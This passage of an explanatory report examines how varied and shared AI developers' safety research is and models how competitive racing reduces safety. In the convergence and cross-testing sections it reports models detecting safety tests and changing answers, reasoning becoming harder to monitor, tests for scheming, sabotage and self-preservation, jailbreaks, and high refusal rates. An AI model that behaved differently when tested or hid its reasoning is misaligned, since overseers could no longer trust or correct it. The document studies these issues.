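Cooperation can increase the number of approaches when one developer's success also benefits the others. Suppose there are five developers, and a success by any of them is worth 100 to each. A developer deciding alone counts only its own 100, so again nobody adds an eighth project. Developers deciding together would count all 500 and run 22 projects. Mergers between competitors usually have the opposite effect. The example also assumes that the developers would fund separate approaches, but they might prefer to put all the money into one that they all favour.

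Spillovers also change which paths developers choose. In the two-path example, moving one team from A to B raised the chance of success from 60% to 76%. If both developers benefit fully from any success, neither gains by joining the other on A, and they would split up if the two paths cost the same. But unusual approaches often cost more. Suppose a success is worth 1,000 to society and 20 to each developer. The 16-point increase from trying B is then worth an extra cost of up to 160 to society, but a developer would pay at most 3.2 extra.

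The standard models fit better when safety is part of what a company sells. Businesses will pay for a coding agent that doesn't delete their files, so a developer can profit from being the only one with a method that prevents such deletions. Researchers may want credit for a new safety method even if their employer can't profit from it. It is unclear how far this makes up for the missing profit, since companies decide how much computing power their researchers get and whether they can publish.

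The motive for killer acquisitions applies less to safety research. A drug company ends a project because the new drug would take sales from an old one, whereas a new safety method rarely threatens a developer's income in that way. Cost-cutting is a more likely danger in a joint project. Managers who find two teams working on the same problem may close the one with weaker results, even if only that team's method would still work on later models.

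## How varied is developers' safety research now, and how much of it do they share?

Developers' safety research covers many topics, but most of the published work falls under a few. In a 2024 count of papers from three leading companies, two topics made up more than 60%. The companies also use broadly similar methods to train their products to behave well. They publish many of their findings and warn each other about weaknesses in their models, but almost no outsiders can see how much safety work they keep private, except a few assessors who now work inside the companies.

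### Counting the research

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author gave the company as an affiliation. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

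The table compares their counts with Arb Research's catalogue of the whole field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The last column adds up the catalogue's entries under the closest headings, which are often broader.

| Topic | Papers from three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Outputs from the whole field, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human or AI feedback | 31 | No close match |
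| Interpretability | 19 | 202 |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 | No close match |
| Safety tests | 9 | 183 |
| Power-seeking | 3 | No close match |
| Honesty | 3 | No close match |
| Safety by design (such as proofs about behaviour) | 2 | 13 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 18 |
| Model organisms (models given a fault so that researchers can study it) | 1 | No close match |
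| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 24 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 0 | 22 |

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares in the first column gives 4.2, which means the papers were about as concentrated as if the companies had spread them evenly over four topics. But this figure depends heavily on the categories. The 31 papers on feedback cover several methods, including debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Splitting those papers into three equal groups would raise the figure to about seven.

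The counts also don't measure whether the methods would fail together. Two papers on different topics may depend on the same assumption, as Dung and Mai's comparison of safety methods suggests.

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether companies had commercial reasons to work on each topic, considering reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had plenty of reason to pursue it. Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or safety by design, and didn't expect companies' incentives to work on these topics to grow much. They thought the topics might progress slowly without support from governments, charities or universities.

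By 2025, researchers in the field were working on both topics that had no company papers in the earlier count. That doesn't show that the companies had broadened their research, because Arb Research's catalogue also covers universities, non-profits and independent researchers. The catalogue is also less reliable than a careful count. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from one of the organisations covered found real links listed under invented titles.

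The number of papers on a method is a poor guide to how many people work on it. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment (repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour through training). The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 2 to 20 work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The staff ratio is therefore at least 25 to 1, but the review lists 18 outputs for the first method and 4 for the second. Much of the work of making a product safe probably never becomes a paper.

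### Where developers have converged

Most leading developers rely on training from feedback. In the basic version, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works less well when people can't judge an answer, such as a long program with a subtle flaw. Developers can use another AI system to rate answers, but it may miss the same flaw or share the first model's faults.

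Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, in documents that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. The two companies' training techniques differ. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and those judgements become training feedback. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about the rules before it answers. But both could fail if a model learned to follow the written rules in tests without adopting the aims behind them.

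Another common method is to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This has worked well because models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, but they need to less and less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that written reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight. Developers that relied on this method alone would all be losing their main safeguard at the same time.

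Using several methods gives some protection against this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and use, and adversarial audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also uses AI agents to audit models. Each approach can catch problems that another misses. For example, monitoring real use could catch a model that behaves well only in tests. OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may change their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

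Companies differ more in how thoroughly they apply these methods. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and work with outside testers. The reviewers gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. These differences add little useful variety, since a company that skips a test isn't exploring an alternative to it.

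### A disagreement over interpretability

Developers and smaller companies disagree much more about how to understand what happens inside a model. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Early researchers tried to find out what each neuron does in an image model called InceptionV1, and found that some seemed to respond to unrelated things. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts stores unrelated ones in the same neurons.

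Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly. They trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the network's activity into simpler features. Arb Research lists 44 outputs from 2025 on this approach, more than on any other interpretability topic.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the early evidence. He had accepted the superposition explanation himself, but now blames flaws in InceptionV1's design, which weak research tools made look worse. With later design improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer. He also argues that most neurons in language models have one main function.

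The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire researchers switched off all but the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). In the parts of the network they tested, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold, which leaves researchers more neurons to explain in larger models.

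Two researchers at Anthropic also found reasons to return to studying neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron helped produce the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, a passage about who wrote a Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

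The largest companies' interpretability teams now focus less on fully explaining networks. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's team would concentrate on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months, such as reading a model's internal activity to catch misbehaviour the model doesn't write about. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, have also increased the need to work out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress on them.

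Both moves make sense if dangerous models may arrive soon. But two leading teams have reduced their work on full explanations just as new evidence suggests that these may be easier to find than the teams thought. Anthropic still does some basic research, and Goodfire is a separate group with its own view. If Cammarata is right, a few misleading examples turned much of the field away from a good approach, which is the kind of mistake that early convergence can cause. Only a relatively small group will have spent time testing that approach if he is wrong.

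### What developers share

Published papers, blog posts and free software reach the most people. Researchers can also learn about failures from them. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks before it changed direction.

Developers exchange more sensitive information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the arrangement leaves out SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers. The Forum explains in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that it kept these exchanges narrow so that the people building safeguards would get information they could use. Companies may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or creating training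 data to fix a known problem.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that in its first year, companies exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and other vulnerabilities. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and cybersecurity that could have harmless or harmful uses. It reports that the sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures that would let outsiders judge their size.

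A company warned about a jailbreak can still choose its own fix, but shared guidance and test data are more likely to make companies' safeguards similar. The Forum plans to invite other frontier developers to take part, which would give more companies both the warnings and the shared materials.

The Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't clearly include safety methods that failed in research. A company that spends six months on a new training technique and finds that it has no effect may therefore have nothing to report under the agreement, even though sharing that result would prevent more repeated work than sharing another jailbreak.

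### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from testing each other's models

For the 2025 exercise, both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put developers' instructions above users', resisted jailbreaks, avoided false statements, and schemed. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

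OpenAI found that the Claude models were strong at following the priority order of instructions but weaker than its o3 and o4-mini models at resisting jailbreaks. In tests for false statements, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements. Testing both companies' models on the same questions made it easier to see that the companies had balanced caution and usefulness differently.

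Anthropic found no serious misalignment in the OpenAI models. The o3 model did best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The o4-mini model did well in OpenAI's jailbreak tests but worse in Anthropic's misuse tests. These tests measured different things, so the results don't conflict, but a company using only the jailbreak tests could have formed too favourable a view of the model.

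It is less clear what either company found that the other had missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results largely matched its own and pointed to weaknesses it was already working on. However, a company has little reason to announce that a rival found something it had overlooked.

The tests also had limitations. People had developed some of OpenAI's prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI reused them word for word on others. Claude did well, but people attacking Claude directly might have found different weaknesses. Automatic grading also caused errors, and in one jailbreak test Claude looked worse than o3 until researchers accounted for them.

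VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic argued for testing by other companies on the grounds that no single team can explore every idea for evaluating a model. But such testing depends on access that a competitor can withdraw. Techzine reports that Anthropic later cut off some of OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute that both companies called unrelated to the tests.

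A company can also test its rivals' public models without an exchange. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Such tests can cover more companies, but the tester can't ask developers to relax safeguards and can't easily check its findings against theirs.

### What developers keep private

Delaney and colleagues list several reasons a company might not publish safety research. Some of this research also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors or foreign governments. Explaining exactly how a safeguard works may help people get around it. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend the time writing a paper.

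These reasons apply more to some topics than others, which could distort the counts. Companies can usually publish interpretability research without much risk, but some robustness research would help attackers. If the three companies had published all their interpretability studies but only a third of their robustness studies, the real totals would be 19 interpretability studies and 30 robustness studies, making robustness the larger topic. Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed to check this.

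Companies leave things out even when they share confidentially. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing an advantage, or if they are unsure what they may legally exchange. It also cautions that careless rules could turn a voluntary warning into an incident the company must formally report. A company might then keep an early warning to itself.

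### Staff, funders and AI assistants

Companies can also become more alike because the same people, money and tools influence them. The evidence here shows only that these links exist, so any effect on companies' choice of safety methods is an inference.

Researchers who change employers bring their training and opinions with them, even if they can't take confidential documents. But people also leave because they disagree with their employer. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought Sam Altman was commercialising AI too quickly, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). They brought much of the same technical knowledge to the new company, where they could pursue different priorities. Researchers who move between existing companies probably do more to spread known methods than to create new ones.

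A large funder could narrow research by supporting only the methods it favours, or widen it by paying for topics that companies neglect. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the Arb Research catalogue. Delaney and colleagues also used one of the funder's earlier research agendas to draw up their categories, so its view of the field may have influenced both counts. Frontier developers pay for their own research, so outside funders probably affect them less than they affect academics and non-profits.

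AI research assistants may become a stronger influence on how varied safety research is. If researchers at every company asked the same system which experiment to run next, they could end up with similar projects, as happened in the simulations of AI advice. Frontier developers can use their own models, so they needn't all rely on one assistant. But models from different companies share many errors, and whatever causes this may also make their advice overlap. AI assistants could also increase variety by reducing the labor that experiments require, because a small team could test an unpopular idea without persuading a large company to staff it.

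## Why would competition lead developers to spend less on safety?

Competition can lead developers to spend less on safety because the developer that finishes first keeps most of the reward, while everyone shares the risk it took to get there. Several researchers have modelled this as a race, and in most of their models, more rivals and bigger prizes make the race more dangerous. How dangerous it becomes depends on numbers nobody knows. Rivals who can watch and respond to each other may be able to avoid racing.

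### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

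A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

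Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But if the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

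s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being a careless winner.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. The table applies them to races with μ = 2.

| Teams and hostility | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
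|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes these races more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. The most capable team still wins, so a very careless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader needs just enough of a lead to discourage the second-place team. If its lead is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Two strong teams with equal capabilities will therefore give up nearly all their precautions.

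These patterns have exceptions. If capability matters little and the teams are not very hostile, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to have low capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

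In this model, reducing hostility between teams always makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could do this by sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is worth giving up some safety for. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a two-player version. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes a team much more likely to win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because teams gain more by giving up safety.

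Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's progress. Teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, but spend less on safety when they discover they are close. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a performance lead of 0.1 gives a team more than a 65% chance of winning. If luck plays a larger role than that, public knowledge is safer.

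They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and rushed to build its own. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed a close rival and led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases suggest that both effects are plausible, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they can't show which effect is more common.

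Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the path to the technology becomes clearer. American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. If AI follows the same pattern, telling rivals about each other's progress could be fairly safe early on but more dangerous near the end.

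In another version of the race, the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because some of the benefit of its care goes to its rival. This version is probably closer to AI development, where several companies train and use powerful models at the same time.

### When being careful pays

A developer may prefer to be careful as long as its rivals are careful too. In the research paper behind OpenAI's 2019 article on cooperation, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield explain that whether this choice is rational depends on how much the developer trusts its rivals and on four payoffs.

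Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. They get 60 each if both are careful and 30 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 50 and the careful one gets 10. If p is the chance that the other developer is careful, being careful pays when

60p + 10(1 − p) > 50p + 30(1 − p),

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Any of these changes would lower the required trust to one-half:

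- The reward when both are careful rises from 60 to 70.
- The reward for rushing alone falls from 50 to 40.
- The payoff for being careful alone rises from 10 to 20.
- The payoff when both rush falls from 30 to 20.

Standards can change these incentives. A company that makes an unusual USB connector gains little, because its product won't work with most devices. The European Union barred the sale of electronics made with lead solder, so a company that complied had little risk of losing sales there to one that didn't.

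If rushing alone yielded 70, trust would not be enough, because each developer would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. Some leaders of AI companies describe their situation as the more hopeful kind, in which developers would hold back if they trusted the others to do the same. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

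### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much safety a developer must gain to accept a month's delay. In his model, each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, and the race takes 18 months.

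Every developer's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for capability research doubles the speed of that research. A developer that halves the share of its computing power used for capability research therefore finishes only about four months later, after 22 months instead of 18.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. The hazard comes partly from having a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one. If a developer has S units of safety knowledge, the hazard is e^(−S) times what it would be with none. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 units, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

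Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to build up, but it also means living with each dangerous model for longer. If H is the total hazard over the whole race, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which an extra month of delay lowers H. If V is 1%, a month's delay lowers H by 0.01.

Suppose N developers are level, and one of them considers finishing a month later. The delay has three effects on its expected payoff:

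1. The developer's own models account for only one Nth of the total hazard, so its delay lowers H by V/N.
2. The developer has to wait longer for its reward, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
3. The developer is less likely to win the commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, so a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). If the prize is a share π of everything the developers stand to gain together, this costs the developer a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff.

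The delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slows all the developers together, nobody's chance of winning changes and the delay lowers H by the full V, so they should accept it if V is at least r, or 0.25%. A racing developer therefore refuses many delays that would benefit the developers as a group.

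The prize accounts for most of the gap, adding 7.5 percentage points to the threshold. The hazard externality, the part of the risk that falls on the other developers, adds only 0.5 points. The threshold also rises with the number of developers. If the prize is three times what each developer keeps without winning, as in the main example, the threshold is 5.0% for two developers and 10.6% for four.

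In Gan's model, competition leaves safety researchers less time before the most dangerous AI models arrive. It doesn't reduce safety spending, which Gan fixes at 5%.

### What racing costs in the model

In his main results, Gan compares three racing developers with the same developers under other conditions. The race length in the second row follows from his formula.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
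|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No advantage in finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to cause this behaviour, and what would happen if competition disappeared, but not whether competition is actually that strong.

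If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the racing threshold falls to 1.7% a month and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. If the chance is below about 12%, developers in the model race even without a prize, because impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push them past the assumed speed.

The 69-month race isn't a recommendation either, because its length maximises the developers' joint payoff at the end of the race. That payoff excludes their income from customers during the race and what everyone else would gain from better AI or lose in a catastrophe.

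### Publishing every capability finding

Developers could also lose their reason to race if they all published every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same knowledge, so nobody could get ahead and speed would no longer affect who wins the prize. A developer that did more research would bring the finish closer for everyone and raise the hazard they all share. Gan shows that each developer would then make the same trade-off between risk and delay as under a common rule, and all of them would slow down.

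Real publication falls short of this in three ways. Developers publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. With the numbers above, a developer that finished three months early because of the delay would have about 25% better odds against each rival. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to race on that part. Finally, foreign rivals can read what they publish, which the model leaves out. A foreign company that used the findings without publishing its own could take the lead and restart the race.

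The result is about sharing capability research, not about knowing how far a rival has got. In Armstrong's model, a team that learns about a rival's lead still has to catch up. If it could use the rival's findings, the lead would disappear. Sharing only safety methods wouldn't have this effect, because the first developer to finish would still win the prize.

### Why better safety can speed up the race

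Racing developers respond to extra safety by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety spending rose from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the developers raised their capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the budget allowed. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would reduce it to 4%.

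More productive safety research also leads developers to speed up. If each month of this research produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the extra speed cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

If developers share a method that makes development less dangerous, they have less reason to wait, so some of the method's benefit will disappear unless something also limits their speed. Most of the benefit remains in these examples, so the methods are still worth sharing. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord, whose audits cover safety but not speed.

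### Restraint by one developer

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's example, if one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. But if the prize is small compared with what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, a slight slowdown by one leads the others to speed up.

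Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about restraint by one company. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety, and a firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too, provided it can't easily abandon the commitment. Commitments help in both models if rivals respond this way, so the models differ on when rivals will.

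They also find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. With enough firms, all of them race, even though building artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it had dropped out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

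Suppose winning is worth 50 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −100, and there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Winning is worth −10 on average (60% of 50, minus 40% of 100). But if the firm drops out and a rival wins, it can expect −40, so it stays in. This could explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about catastrophe while still racing. The same payoffs also give them a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.

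In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence closer, but when there are few firms it can also make it safer, because each can put more into both speed and safety. Limiting computing power is therefore a less reliable remedy than it seems. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of firms can sometimes help, although a merger could also lead developers to try fewer safety methods.

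Gan's results are only partly consistent with this. If adding a developer leaves the industry's total hazard at a given speed unchanged, each developer races harder. If each developer instead adds its own fixed hazard, developers may each slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in his examples with up to five developers.

### Can rivals keep each other slow?

Gan's developers choose one research share and keep it for the whole race, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up. This is partly why a voluntary pledge fails in his model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one is ahead of safety knowledge, and no risk otherwise.

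Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 8% and lowers its rival's by 4%, and safety can improve only half as fast as capability. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4% a year, compared with 2% if both slow down to the pace of safety. Racing together is therefore worth the risk if the yearly chance of disaster is below about 2%.

If the rival will race regardless, a leading firm that slows to the pace of safety gives up half of its 8% growth. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the yearly risk is above about 4%. When the risk is between 2% and 4%, the firms can end up either racing or going slowly. Both prefer to go slowly, but each will race if it expects the other to. Trust matters most in this range, because the firms only need to agree on which outcome to expect.

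Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each firm can see its rival's models only when the rival releases them, a year after building them. A firm could then race for a year before its rival noticed, and gain a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, firms can hold each other back only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies could shorten the delay.

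That seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that knowledge of rivals adds danger, but the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't respond later. If firms can respond, seeing a rival's progress also lets them deter that rival from racing. Which effect is stronger for AI developers probably depends on whether they have already agreed to hold back. News that a rival is close may make them rush if they have no agreement, but if they have one, they can use the news to check whether the rival is keeping its word.

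Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped development doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart development once they stop, and each notices that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, both may race until disaster, because the first to stop would fall too far behind. But when the firms only partly trust each other, a shorter delay can tempt each to wait until it sees the other stop. An agreement that requires both to slow down on the same date would avoid this problem.

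### What the models leave out

Developers can earn money by making their products safe. As OpenAI's article points out, people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. If a month of extra testing attracted as many customers as the delay lost, the prize would drop out of Gan's formula and the racing threshold would fall from 8.3% to 0.75%. So the models probably overstate the pressure to neglect faults that customers can see. But customers can't easily judge whether a company's next model will escape its control, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no say in the purchase.

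Liability could also slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they bore some of society's losses from a disaster. Gan's scenario in which each developer counts all the hazard from its own research gives a rough idea of the effect, because it is like making developers compensate their rivals in full. The risk falls from 75% to 33%. Making developers compensate the public as well would slow them further. But a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the courts. Liability would work better if developers had to insure themselves in advance, or if they also paid for smaller accidents that gave warning of larger ones.

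None of these models includes a choice between safety methods. In Armstrong's model, safety is a single number, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, it improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. In Gan's, developers accumulate one kind of knowledge, which always works on stronger AI models. In economists' models of research variety, firms can choose between approaches, but these models usually leave out the danger of going too fast.

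The value of extra time depends on this gap. In Gan's model, if safety research produces no useful knowledge, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. Delay could similarly bring no benefit if every developer spent the extra time on a method that fails on more capable models.

Suppose a year's work on a method that succeeds cuts the hazard to 36% of its original level, as in Gan's example. Suppose also that each method has a 40% chance of being useless. If all the developers study the same method, the hazard after a year averages 62% of its original level. If they study two methods whose chances of failure are independent, and everyone adopts one that works, it averages 46%. This assumes that they can study two methods as quickly as one.

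## Has competition made developers cut corners?

Competition has probably led AI developers to shorten some safety tests and weaken some of their promises. Most of the evidence is what people at the companies have said about their reasons. The effect of competition has been measured better in biology, because some biologists race to publish and others have much less reason to. However, in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model while the race continued.

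### Racing to publish protein structures

Biologists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional structure of an important protein. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this competition to measure how rivalry affects the quality of research. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores measure the quality of the work regardless of how important the protein is.

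A scientist who keeps working on a protein structure improves it, but gives a rival more time to publish first. Important proteins attract more teams, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush those the most. They couldn't measure how much competition each scientist feared, so they predicted how often other papers would cite a structure, using only facts available before the work began, such as the protein's species and how many papers had already discussed it. They called this prediction the project's potential.

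They applied it to 20,434 proteins whose structure nobody had deposited before, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. In universities and companies, about 6% of the low-potential projects were in a race with another team, and the share was nearly four percentage points higher for high-potential projects. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were about two-thirds of a standard deviation worse.

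When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the more important ones were still worse, by about half a standard deviation. This suggests that the difference isn't just due to careless scientists preferring famous proteins. Important proteins may also be harder to work on. Large proteins tend to get worse scores, but accounting for size reduced the estimate by only about 10%.

A comparison with structural-genomics groups provides a stricter test. These publicly funded groups try to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. The groups therefore have less reason to care about being first. If important proteins are harder to map, they should be harder for these groups too. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, shows how high-potential projects differed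 from low-potential ones.

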